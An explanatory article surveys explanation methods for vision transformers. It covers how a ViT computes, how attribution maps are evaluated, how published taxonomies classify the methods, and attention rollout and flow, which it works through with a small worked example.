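# Explanation methods for vision transformers and how they are classified

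## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and what an explanation of it can be

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small square patches and passing information between them. It does this through self-attention, an operation taken from language models, where it relates the words of a text to one another. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a nearly unchanged language transformer to image patches. After training on 14 to 300 million images, it approached or beat the best convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which had dominated image recognition until then.

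A vision transformer (ViT) outputs a label for an image but no reason for it. Explanation methods try to supply the reason, usually with an attribution map, which gives each pixel or patch a score meant to measure its contribution to the prediction. The scores are usually displayed as a heat map over the image. There are now enough of these methods that surveys classify them. *Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Kashefi, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) groups them by motivation, structure and application scenario. All of the methods have to work with what the model computes, so this section describes that computation first.

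### From pixels to a class score

Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and the model ViT-B/16 ("B" for base size, 16 for the side of a patch). The photograph divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 altogether. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model strings these out in a line and multiplies them by a learned matrix, and the result is the patch token, a vector of 768 numbers that stands for that patch from here on. (The two 768s coincide by accident. The next larger model turns the same 768 values into 1,024.)

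The model places a learned vector called the class token (CLS) in front of the patch tokens. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the image and starts out the same for every image. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks a place in the sequence, to each of the 197 vectors. Self-attention by itself ignores order, so without position embeddings the model would give an image the same label if its patches were shuffled.

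The 197 vectors now pass through 12 layers of identical construction, each with its own weights. The first half of a layer is self-attention. From every token the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token *i* multiplied by the key of token *j* gives a number for how well the two match, and that number determines how much of *j*'s value flows into *i*. For all tokens at once:

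$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output} = AV$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and *d* is the length of a query, here 64. The softmax turns each row of query-key scores into positive weights that add up to one. Row *i* of the 197 by 197 attention matrix *A* contains token *i*'s attention weights over all tokens, including itself.

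Each layer runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel, then joins their outputs and mixes them with another learned matrix. One image therefore produces 144 attention matrices across the 12 layers, and heads can differ a great deal. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head gathers information. They found that even in the lowest layers some heads span most of the image, while others stay close to the patch they started from. The average distance grows with depth.

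The layer adds the result of attention to the incoming token and does not overwrite it (a residual connection). The second half, the feed-forward layer, then works on each token separately. It widens the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function by the name of GELU, narrows them back to 768 and again adds the result to what came in. With MSA for the multi-head attention, MLP for the feed-forward layer and LN for a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

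$$z'_{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_{\ell})) + z'_{\ell}$$

After the twelfth layer, the model keeps only the class token. A final normalisation and a linear layer turn this token into one score per class. A model trained on the standard categories of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most experiments in this field, produces 1,000 scores. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

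The classifier reads only the final class token, so a patch can affect the result only by passing information to that token through attention in one of the 12 layers, possibly by way of other patches. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that the derivative of the class score with respect to the final patch tokens is therefore zero, which makes it useless to an explanation method. They also call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention weights. The weights determine how much of each value vector flows, but they don't show what the vector contains or what the feed-forward layers do with it afterwards. They are also never negative, although a patch can count against a class.

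### Tokens where a convolutional network has feature maps

A CNN slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a two-dimensional map of where its pattern occurs, and deeper layers compute new channels from earlier ones while keeping the spatial layout. Every layer therefore combines information from nearby positions, and when an object moves left, the responses to it move left too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that in a ViT, only the feed-forward layers are local and shift their responses in this way. Attention is global from the first layer, and the design uses the two-dimensional grid only when the model cuts the image into patches and when engineers resize the position embeddings for a larger image.

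The difference matters because many heat-map methods for CNNs rely on spatial maps. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited how researchers apply one such method to ViTs. Researchers can easily put the 196 patch tokens back into a 14 by 14 grid and treat each token's 768 numbers as channels. They argue that this reshaping serves only for display and does not imply that the transformer represents space internally. This slightly overstates the case, since the trained position embeddings that Dosovitskiy and colleagues inspected encode distance, rows and columns. But the model had to learn this spatial structure, and a token in layer 11 may no longer mainly describe its original patch, because every earlier layer has mixed in content from other tokens.

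All this describes an isotropic transformer, one that keeps a single token grid from the first layer to the last. DeiT, a model that often turns up in explanation experiments, has the same design and differs in its training. Other descendants depart further, and Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested five of them:

- Swin confines attention to local windows and shifts the windows between layers.
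- PVT builds a pyramid of ever coarser grids and saves computation by downsampling the keys and values.
- MaxViT computes attention twice, within local blocks and across a sparse grid that spans the image.
- MobileViT is a lightweight hybrid of convolutions and transformer layers.
- EfficientViT, in the version tested, replaces the softmax attention with a cheaper linear formula that works at several scales.

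None of the five models has a class token, so their attention matrices have no class-token row for an explanation method to read. Their last features again form a spatial map, which in most of them is only 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image.

### What an explanation can be an explanation of

A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing how it predicts, so it could be applied to the ViT-B/16 above unmodified. An intrinsic method is a different model, designed or trained so that its own computation supplies the explanation. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, but being part of the computation is only a weak guarantee that an intrinsic explanation is right. Attention weights are part of the computation in every ViT, and researchers have long disputed whether they explain anything.

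Local explanations, such as attribution maps, concern one decision about one image, while global explanations concern what the model has learned in general. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses bicycles to show why one cannot replace the other. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles from other classes on average. But if both are hidden in a photograph, a network may still correctly classify it as a bicycle from the frame or the rider, and the global explanation then gives the wrong reason for that decision.

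If a photograph shows an elephant and a zebra, a class-specific method returns one map for "elephant" and another for "zebra", while a class-independent method returns the same map for both, which leaves it unclear what the map is evidence for. Raw attention weights are class-independent because the model computes them before any class score exists. Starting from a class score does not guarantee a class-specific map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score of a chosen class backwards through the network, but in the variants that Chefer and colleagues tried on a ViT, the map stayed roughly the same whichever class they chose.

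The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Samek and colleagues give the example of a classifier of handwritten digits that is shown a 3. One heat map colours the whole digit, and most people would accept it. But those strokes also occur in an 8, so they cannot be the whole reason for the answer "3". Another map marks the middle bar and the empty space on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. If the classifier relies on that gap, the second map is the faithful one, even though it highlights blank paper. Samek and colleagues write that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask". A faithful heat map may even mark areas outside the object, since a network may use the surroundings.

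The field has not fully settled whether an explanation map should contain all the pixels of the object or only the few spots that determined the model's decision. Chefer and colleagues call the question unclear and, without choosing either answer, aim for good results on the accepted benchmarks. Three of those benchmarks recur throughout the literature on ViTs.

### The perturbation test

If a map ranks the patches correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly degrade the prediction. Samek and colleagues turned this idea into a general test for heat maps on photographs. They replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random colours, starting with the most relevant. They then averaged the drop in the class score over all the steps, with a larger average drop meaning a better map.

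The version now usual for ViTs comes from Chefer and colleagues, who mask pixels from the highest score to the lowest in a positive test and from the lowest to the highest in a negative test. In each test, they record the share of images that the model still classifies correctly as the masked portion rises from 10% to 90%, then take the area under that curve. A good map gives a small area in the positive test, because accuracy collapses early, and a large one in the negative test. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, follows the same protocol in steps of ten percentage points.

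A random ranking would give the same area in the positive and negative tests, so the two numbers are best read together. Chefer and colleagues report 41.94 in the positive test and 43.49 in the negative test for a form of LRP made for CNNs, so its ranking held hardly any information about what the ViT relied on. Raw attention from the last layer had a much wider gap, with 23.99 and 45.55.

Of the three tests, this one comes closest to measuring faithfulness, since it doesn't rely on human judgments of where the object is. But it uses only the order of the scores, so it can miss a map that wrongly credits the background. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes such a case. GAE, an older method, gives positive scores to the background and to objects of competing classes. As long as these scores stay below those of the target object, the positive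 test shows no difference between GAE and a newer method that avoids this mistake. The negative test does show a difference. The newer method ranks a competing zebra lowest, so the zebra is removed first and the remaining object becomes easier for the model to classify. A high score in the negative test can therefore reflect the removal of counter-evidence as well as irrelevant pixels.

Whether a map has a hard border or graded scores also affects its test results. *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) presents a method that draws a hard border around the patches the model needs. The method does well in the negative test but does worse than methods with graded scores in the positive test, probably because patches inside the border have nearly equal scores, so the order in which they are removed is close to arbitrary. A poor result in the positive test is therefore weak evidence that the border is in the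 wrong place.

The curve can also change with what replaces the removed pixels, for example random colours, blur or flat grey. Samek and colleagues chose random colours on the assumption that a region is relevant if replacing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the score. A photograph with half its pixels removed also resembles little that the model saw in training. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from the damage itself, and the test cannot separate this from the effect of losing evidence.

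### The Pointing Game and the segmentation test

The other two tests compare the map with human annotations of the object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the Pointing Game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). They name an object category that is present in the image, compute the map for it and take the single highest point. If the point lies on an annotated object of that category, or within 15 pixels of one, it is a hit; otherwise it is a miss. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over categories. Zhang and colleagues supply the true label themselves and state that the network's classification accuracy plays no part. Kashefi and colleagues describe the score as a weighted average of classification accuracy and explainability, which does not fit the original rule.

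The pointing game measures whether the peak of the map falls on an object, and it is most useful when the object is small and one of several. It measures very little when objects are large. On VOC07, a standard photo collection, always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5%, while one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 68.1% with one of their networks. On COCO, whose scenes are more crowded, the centre scores only 27.7%. The baseline also depends on how objects are annotated. Nishankar and colleagues used rectangular boxes around ImageNet objects and found that a random point hits 61% of the time. In their data, Grad-CAM, a heat-map method developed for CNNs, reached a perfect score on Swin even though barely half of the map's total weight lay on the object.

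A miss in the Pointing Game does not prove that an explanation is bad. Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet, a failure they attribute to sinks and faucets often appearing together. But if the network has learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map correctly shows what the model relies on, and the Pointing Game still counts it as a miss.

In the segmentation test, which evaluates the whole map, Chefer and colleagues treat each map as a rough outline of the object and compare it with human-drawn outlines for 4,276 ImageNet images. They count every pixel above the map's mean value as part of the object, then compute pixel accuracy (the share of pixels classified correctly) and mean intersection over union, or mIoU (the area the two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together). They also compute mean average precision, or mAP, which uses the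 map's original scores and so does not depend on the threshold. The threshold may have a considerable effect, since their own method beats attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, by 6.5 points in mIoU but only 1.3 in mAP.

The test remains in regular use. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) applies it to DeiT alongside the perturbation test, while acknowledging that evaluating attribution methods is "inherently challenging". The test can show that a map separates foreground from background, which is useful for locating objects without training a detector. As a measure of faithfulness, it is misleading whenever the model uses only part of the object or something outside it. In the example of the 3, the map that colours the whole digit would get a perfect score, while the one that picks out the gap would score poorly.

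Tests that score a map's peak can rank two maps in the opposite order from tests that score how much of the object a map covers. Zhang and colleagues built a contrastive version of their method, which subtracts the evidence for "not this class" and tends to leave only the most distinctive part of an object. It beat the plain version in the Pointing Game on every network and both photo collections. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet picture, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain one on 38.7%.

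## The published taxonomies and their three criteria

Kashefi and colleagues write that they sort explanation methods for ViTs by motivation, structure and application scenario, but they define none of the three. They name these criteria in the abstract and conclusion, but in the chapter where they sort the methods, they list "working procedures, motivations, and structural characteristics", which replaces application scenario with working procedure. Anyone who wants to use the criteria first has to work out what they mean, and the best guide is how Kashefi and colleagues apply them.

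### The criteria, applied to one method

Motivation is a method's intended purpose, which may be to explain a trained classifier, to build one that produces its own explanations, or to make a classifier faster. In the last case, any explanation is a by-product.

Structure covers the parts of the model that a method reads or alters. It involves two questions. The first is which internal quantity the method works on, such as an attention matrix or a patch token. This quantity is called the architectural hook. The second is whether the method changes how the model computes its predictions. Two methods can share a hook but differ on the second question.

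Application scenario is the task and kind of model a method is designed for, such as labelling photographs with an isotropic ViT, outlining objects, or answering questions about a picture. The term probably refers to tasks rather than professions such as radiology, because the only group that Kashefi and colleagues base on it consists of tasks other than classification.

EViT, published by Liang and colleagues in 2022 and unrelated to EfficientViT, measures how much the class token attends to each patch token. It keeps the patches that receive the most attention and fuses the rest into a single token. The motivation is speed. The method uses the class-token row of the attention matrix, and it changes the model because later layers receive fewer tokens. The application scenario is image classification with a model that has a class token. The remaining patches also give a rough picture of what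 the model went on to use, and Liang and colleagues displayed them to show this.

### The five groups of 2023

Kashefi and colleagues classify 28 methods in a single diagram with five branches, rather than grouping them separately under each of the three criteria. Each method appears only once in the diagram.

The first branch, common attribution methods, contains techniques for scoring the input features of neural networks in general. Researchers have applied some of these, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, directly to ViTs. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Researchers had to adapt other methods first, including LRP and SHAP, which divides credit among the pixels using a rule from game theory. The second branch, attention-based methods, ranges from plain displays of attention weights to formulas that combine those weights with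 gradients.

Pruning-based methods remove tokens, patches, heads or whole blocks that contribute little. Kashefi and colleagues divide this category further. A pruning method is explicitly explainable if its designers wanted explanations (IA-RED², X-Pruner and Vision DiffMask), and implicitly explainable if they wanted efficiency but the result also helps to interpret the model (DynamicViT and EViT). It is possibly explainable if its designers never mentioned explanation but Kashefi and colleagues see some potential for it (Patch Slimming and HVT). This last label is generous, since almost any method that shortens the token sequence could qualify.

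Inherently explainable methods are supposed to be intrinsic. ViT-NeT is, because it reaches its decisions through a tree of learned prototypes. But the branch also contains ViT-CX, which is not intrinsic because it explains an already trained model by masking its input. The fifth branch, other tasks, includes eX-ViT, a model that outlines objects with little supervision, and a method by Chefer and colleagues for transformers that process images and text together.

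Only the attention-based branch gets a systematic comparison of explanatory properties. Kashefi and colleagues compare its eight methods on five points. The table below omits the first point, whether the method is attention-based, because all eight are. "Backbone" means the underlying model. BERT is a language model, and CLIP is a model that matches images with text.

| Method | Class-specific | Multi-modal | Backbone | Date |
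|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | no | no | ViT, DeiT | 2017 |
| Attention rollout | no | no | ViT, DeiT | 2020 |
| Attention flow | no | no | ViT, DeiT | 2020 |
| Partial LRP | no | no | ViT | 2019 |
| Grad-SAM | yes | no | ViT | 2021 |
| Beyond Attention | yes | yes | ViT | 2021 |
| TAM | yes | no | ViT, DeiT | 2021 |
| Beyond Intuition | yes | yes | BERT, ViT, CLIP | 2023 |

"Beyond Attention" is the relevance method that Chefer and colleagues presented in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Two of the dates are earlier than the ViT because those methods were first published in work on language. The class-specificity column is the most useful. All four methods marked "yes" use gradients, and none of the four marked "no" do. Gradient use is therefore a better basis for dividing the branch than its name, and a user can tell from it which methods can give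 separate maps for the elephant and the zebra. The multi-modal column is less reliable, because the "yes" for Beyond Attention seems to come from a later extension, which Kashefi and colleagues file under other tasks.

### Sorting by origin and by ingredient

Stassin, Corduant and colleagues submitted *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (2023) two days after the date on Kashefi and colleagues' preprint, and they took a different approach. They first criticize taxonomies in general, which sort explanation methods by how a method extracts information from the model, by the form of the result, or by paired concepts such as local and global. Different taxonomies use the same name for different categories and different names for the same category, and papers usually don't state which taxonomy they follow. Stassin and colleagues add that authors tend to present their categories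 as mutually exclusive, though in practice they rarely are.

Their own scheme for ViTs has two levels. The first separates methods that began with CNNs from methods designed for ViTs. The second divides the CNN group into gradient, perturbation and class-activation methods, and the ViT group into attention, gradient and perturbation methods. Each level uses one principle, which is tidier than the five branches. This is also easier to do because they cover only post-hoc methods and don't have to place pruned or self-explaining models. Even so, they put LRP in the ViT group, although its inventors made it for image networks years before the ViT existed.

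Fantozzi and Naldi (2024), in *The Explainability of Transformers*, cover transformers for every kind of data. They found 279 papers in the Scopus database and kept 95. Their scheme, which started as a revision of the one by Kashefi and colleagues, sorts methods by the component they use to arrive at an explanation: activations (the outputs of neurons), attention, gradients or perturbation. The scheme differs in letting a method belong to a combination of components. The four components allow 15 combinations, and Fantozzi and Naldi devote a section to 11 of them: the four single ones, all six pairs and one triple.

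The scheme works better as a list of ingredients than as a list of "components", because attention is a component of a transformer, but perturbation is something a researcher does to the input, and a gradient is computed from the whole network. The scheme also has no separate category for self-explaining models, so Yu and Xiang's pruning method, which Kashefi and colleagues count as explicitly explainable, is listed among the applications of LRP.

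Allowing combined categories doesn't settle where every method belongs. Fantozzi and Naldi classify Chefer and colleagues' relevance method under activation plus attention, but the formula they print for it also multiplies by the gradient of the attention matrix. By their own rule, it should be under activation plus attention plus gradient. They report that attention alone has the most papers, while activation plus attention has the most citations, nearly twice as many as attention alone. Reclassifying a much-cited method may change the citation ranking.

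A comparison of five methods shows how far the three schemes diverge:

| Method | Kashefi and colleagues | Stassin and colleagues | Fantozzi and Naldi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | common attribution | from CNNs, gradient | gradient + perturbation |
| LRP | common attribution | for ViTs, gradient | activation |
| Beyond Attention | attention-based | for ViTs, gradient | activation + attention |
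| TAM | attention-based | for ViTs, gradient | attention + gradient + perturbation |
| ViT-CX | inherently explainable | for ViTs, perturbation | activation + perturbation |

Most of these differing classifications are compatible, since a method can be attention-based and also use gradients. The last row contains a contradiction, because ViT-CX is a post-hoc method, whereas inherently explainable models are intrinsic.

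### Wider surveys, and tables of what a method needs

Two surveys from 2025 cover more than ViTs. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. Foundation models complicate any scheme that classifies methods by what they explain, because researchers both try to explain these models and use them to build explainable ones. The journal version, *Explainability and vision foundation models* (2025), sorts the literature by "architectural characteristics", so its main criterion is structure.

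Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, give up the tree altogether. They tag each method on four dimensions:

- Intent is passive for post-hoc methods and active for intrinsic ones.
- Object is a single decision, a class of images or the model's whole logic.
- Presentation is the form in which the explanation reaches the user, for instance a score, a heat map or a set of example images.
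- Methodology is association, intervention or counterfactual, three levels borrowed from work on causation: noticing what goes together, changing something to see what follows, and asking what would have happened otherwise.

A method can carry several tags even within one dimension. The two values of intent belong to the half of the structure criterion that concerns changes to the model, although Wan and colleagues describe intent as the purpose of introducing interpretability, which sounds like motivation. EViT's motivation is clearly speed, but it has no obvious intent in this sense. None of the four dimensions covers architecture, so a user can't tell from the tags whether a method needs attention matrices.

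In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues tabulated 13 methods in four families (gradient, class activation, attention and perturbation) and marked whether each method can run on CNNs and on ViTs. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, September 2026) tabulates each family's assumption about the model and checks that assumption against a CNN, a standard ViT and five later transformers.

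| Family | Assumption | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | smooth gradients | CNN; degraded or unstable on transformers |
| Class activation | a final spatial feature map | CNN, Swin, PVT, MaxViT, MobileViT; degraded or unstable on ViT; not EfficientViT |
| Attention | softmax attention and a class token | ViT only |
| Perturbation | access to the output | all seven |
| Classic LRP | a rule for every type of module | CNN only |

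For someone with a trained Swin, these five rows are more useful than any of the groupings by ingredient, because they rule out a whole family of methods at once. However, some of the crosses that the table is based on don't distinguish poor results from methods that can't run at all. Grad-CAM does run on EfficientViT but returns a nearly uniform map, so its cross there marks a bad result. Classic LRP gets a cross for the ViT, although Chefer and colleagues did run a form of it on that model, with poor results. The table in *HiLRP* also has a sixth row, for the method that the paper introduces. That row has a tick for MobileViT, but the paper's text lists MobileViT among the models that the method doesn't yet cover.

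Two methods changed families between August and September. GradientSHAP moved from gradient to perturbation, where it fits badly because that family assumes access to the output alone, and GradientSHAP needs gradients. AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules for the inside of a transformer layer, moved from attention to LRP. This second move changes the explanation for why AttnLRP does not carry over to hierarchical transformers, a limitation both papers report. The August table attributes it to the lack of a class-token attention matrix in these models, which suggests giving up on them. *HiLRP* attributes it to missing rules for operations such as merging patches or shifting windows, which suggests writing those rules, as Nishankar and colleagues did in that paper.

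### The objection to mixed principles

The published criticism of the five groups is brief. Fantozzi and Naldi write that the taxonomy relies on "a mixture of criteria", since it places the type of task alongside the component that a method uses. The argument can be made more general:

1. Classes on one level exclude each other reliably only if one principle divides them. A library that shelves by language has one place for each book. If it has a shelf for French books and next to it a shelf for large books, a large French book has two places.
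2. Kashefi and colleagues mark off each of their five groups by a different feature. For common attribution it is generality, for attention-based methods the hook, for pruning the change to the model, for inherently explainable methods the design, and for the last group the task.
3. One method can have several of these features.
4. So one method can belong to several groups, and its place depends on which feature the person sorting looks at first. Kashefi and colleagues give no order of precedence.

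Some methods fit more than one group. EViT prunes tokens, and it uses attention weights to choose which ones. eX-ViT is a segmentation model designed to be explainable, and X-Pruner is a model-pruning method also designed to be explainable. These methods are typical of their groups, so the overlap isn't limited to unusual cases. The first two groups overlap little, however, because a method that needs attention matrices can't work on every network.

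The diagram's untidiness matters because Kashefi and colleagues draw conclusions from its groups. They criticise pruning methods because most of them lack quantitative tests of their explanations. But four of the seven methods in that group were designed for efficiency, so the missing tests are hardly a failing in those four. The criticism applies only to methods designed for explanation, and the group includes methods regardless of their purpose. Kashefi and colleagues also warn that inherently explainable models are often less accurate than black boxes. A reader would be wrong to apply this to ViT-CX, which leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged.

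One can defend the overlap between the groups because Kashefi and colleagues introduce them "to provide a clear overview", which doesn't require each method to belong to only one group. The five headings quickly show a reader new to the field what kinds of methods exist. They move from general tools to tools for transformers, then to modified models and finally to other tasks, which is a sensible order for a survey.

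The reply is a good defence of the headings but a weaker one of the diagram, because Kashefi and colleagues also call the groups "distinct", call the whole a taxonomy and put every method on one branch without cross-references. A reader who looks under attention-based methods, for example, will not find EViT. The overview also has no branch for research on global explanations, which it mentions only as a suggestion for future work. So the five groups are a reasonable guide to the literature, but a poor basis for saying that a type of method is faithful or well tested.

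### Three coordinates instead of five groups

An alternative is to describe each method by its value on all three criteria instead of assigning it to a single category. EViT would be "speed; class-token attention, model changed; classification", and attention rollout would be "explanation; attention matrices of all layers, model unchanged; classification". The two are on different branches of Kashefi and colleagues' diagram, but both use attention weights as a measure of importance. If attention weights are a poor measure of importance, both methods have the same flaw. Most arguments about faithfulness concern a particular hook (here, attention weights), so including the hook in every description makes it clear which methods the evidence applies to.

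Using coordinates also has drawbacks. It requires splitting structure into the hook and the change to the model, which makes four criteria instead of three. The criteria also aren't independent. Wan and colleagues concede that intent, object and presentation together largely determine the choice of technique. For ViTs, a method that reads the class-token row only works on models with a class token, so the hook determines part of the application scenario. Some of the description is therefore redundant, but this is a less serious problem than a wrong label.

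Motivation is the weakest of the criteria because it depends on designers' stated aims. Two teams could publish the same computation, one to speed up a model and the other to explain it, and the resulting map would be equally faithful. Motivation can therefore be ignored when judging whether an explanation is right. It does help predict which tests a paper will contain, and it explains why a paper on token pruning may report speed measurements but no perturbation test.

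Disputes about placement remain when methods are classified by coordinates. Someone still has to decide whether GradientSHAP perturbs or differentiates, and it does both. Coordinates can record this as a second value in one column, whereas a tree would force the method onto another branch.

Deciding how finely to record the hook is harder. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to ViTs, out of more than 550 in their initial search, and saw that the name covers many different computations. They therefore describe each adaptation by where it takes its features, what it uses as the gradient target, how it turns tokens back into an image grid and how it aggregates the results. Papers often leave these choices unstated, so two studies can report results for "Grad-CAM on a ViT" and match on every coordinate above, but have tested different methods.

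## Methods that read attention weights alone

Of the eight methods that Kashefi and colleagues call attention-based, only raw attention, attention rollout and attention flow use attention weights alone. All three start from the final class token and score each patch by how much of its information reached that token.

### Raw attention, rollout and flow

Raw attention takes the attention matrix of one layer, usually the last, averages it over the heads and keeps the class token's row. It then drops the class token's weight on itself, which leaves one score per patch.

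A high attention weight on a token in a later layer doesn't show that the corresponding image patch mattered, because earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema worked on language models, and others later applied both methods to images.

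Tracing has to include the residual connection, which adds each token to whatever attention brings in. If $V_l$ holds the tokens entering layer *l* and $W_{att}$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads, then

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_{att}V_l = (W_{att} + I)\,V_l$$

The identity matrix *I* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it stands for each token passing itself on. The rows of the sum add up to two, and halving them gives the matrix that both methods use:

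$$A = 0.5\,W_{att} + 0.5\,I$$

Without *I*, a token would keep its earlier content only to the extent that it attended to itself. The derivation is rough because it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layer and assumes an equal split between old and new content.

Rollout treats the entries of *A* as proportions. It multiplies them along every path from an input patch to the final class token and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices of all *L* layers:

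$$\mathrm{rollout} = A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Flow treats the same entries as the capacities of pipes. For each input token separately, it computes the maximum flow between that token and the final class token, so the narrowest pipe limits each path. Abnar and Zuidema give the computation required as proportional to $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, with *d* layers and *n* tokens. For 12 layers and 197 tokens, the second figure is about 466,000 times the first. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments because it needs too much computation.

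The later layer must stand on the left of the product, because row *i* of an attention matrix lists what token *i* takes in from the layer below. Published formulas differ on this. Abnar and Zuidema put the later layer on the left, as do Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*. Chefer and colleagues print the product as $\hat{A}^{(1)}\hat{A}^{(2)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(B)}$, which looks reversed. But they number the layers of the network from the output back to the input, and if their blocks follow the same convention, the formula is correct. Kashefi and colleagues reprint it without that numbering, so anyone who codes it with block 1 as the first layer will get a different map. (Both papers also use $I + W_{att}$ without halving, which is harmless because it multiplies every score by the same factor.)

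### Two layers and two patches

A model with a class token, two patches p1 and p2 and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. These are its attention weights:

| Token taking in content | from CLS | from p1 | from p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, p1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, p2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Raw attention from the last layer gives p2 three times the score of p1. For rollout, mixing each row half and half with the identity turns the layer 2 row into (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the layer 1 rows into (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The class token's final row is then

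$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1\,(0.05, 0.9, 0.05) + 0.3\,(0.05, 0.05, 0.9) = (0.38,\ 0.285,\ 0.335)$$

The lead of p2 over p1 has shrunk from threefold to 0.335 against 0.285. In layer 1, the class token took in much more of p1 than of p2. The residual connection carried that content forward, but the last layer's attention weights don't show it. Flow gives both patches 0.45.

Much of this result depends on the identity matrix. Without it, rollout gives a p1 of 0.34 and a p2 of 0.54. If the identity matrix makes up nine tenths of each matrix instead of half, the scores are 0.075 and 0.077. The attention weights do not determine which share is right for a given model.

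The order of multiplication can even change which patch scores higher. Suppose each patch in layer 2 attends only to itself. The correct product doesn't use the two patches' rows from that layer, because the classifier takes no input from the final patch tokens. The reversed product does use them and gives (0.36, 0.36, 0.28), so p1 scores higher than p2.

### The argument that attention explains a prediction

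People who display attention weights as an explanation rarely spell out their reasoning, but it needs something like these steps:

1. The attention weights take part in computing the prediction.
2. The token at a patch's position still stands for that patch.
3. The larger a token's weight, the more that token affects the prediction.
4. If the weights had been very different, the prediction would have been different too.
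5. So the patches with the largest weights are the reason for the prediction.

Nobody disputes that the attention weights take part in the computation, but the other premises are all open to challenge. The experiments that test them come mainly from research on text.

The assumption that a token still represents its own part of the input becomes less reliable with depth. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 when a recurrent network had first mixed the words together, and about 0.65 when each word went through the encoder separately. Abnar and Zuidema found a similar effect in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by blanking out one word at a time. Raw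 attention correlated with importance at 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Rollout and flow reached about 0.7 in the last layer, so tracing the weights back recovered most of the lost correlation. Tracing didn't help much in a larger sentiment model, where no method's correlation with input gradients exceeded 0.14.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether tokens with larger attention weights have larger effects on a model's output. They considered only the tokens that enter the attention layer, without asking what those tokens represent. They removed the token with the largest weight, rescaled the remaining weights and compared the effect with that of removing a random token. The top token nearly always had the larger effect, but in 84 to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class.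 They then removed tokens in ranked order until the class changed. In ten of their 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half the texts. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

The most disputed premise was that different weights would produce a different prediction. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random and found that the output often barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was the same. They argue that if both sets of weights lead to the same output, neither word can be called the cause.

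In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply that Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights directly, one text at a time, without using the parameters that normally produce them, so their results don't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have several explanations, so finding another doesn't refute the original.

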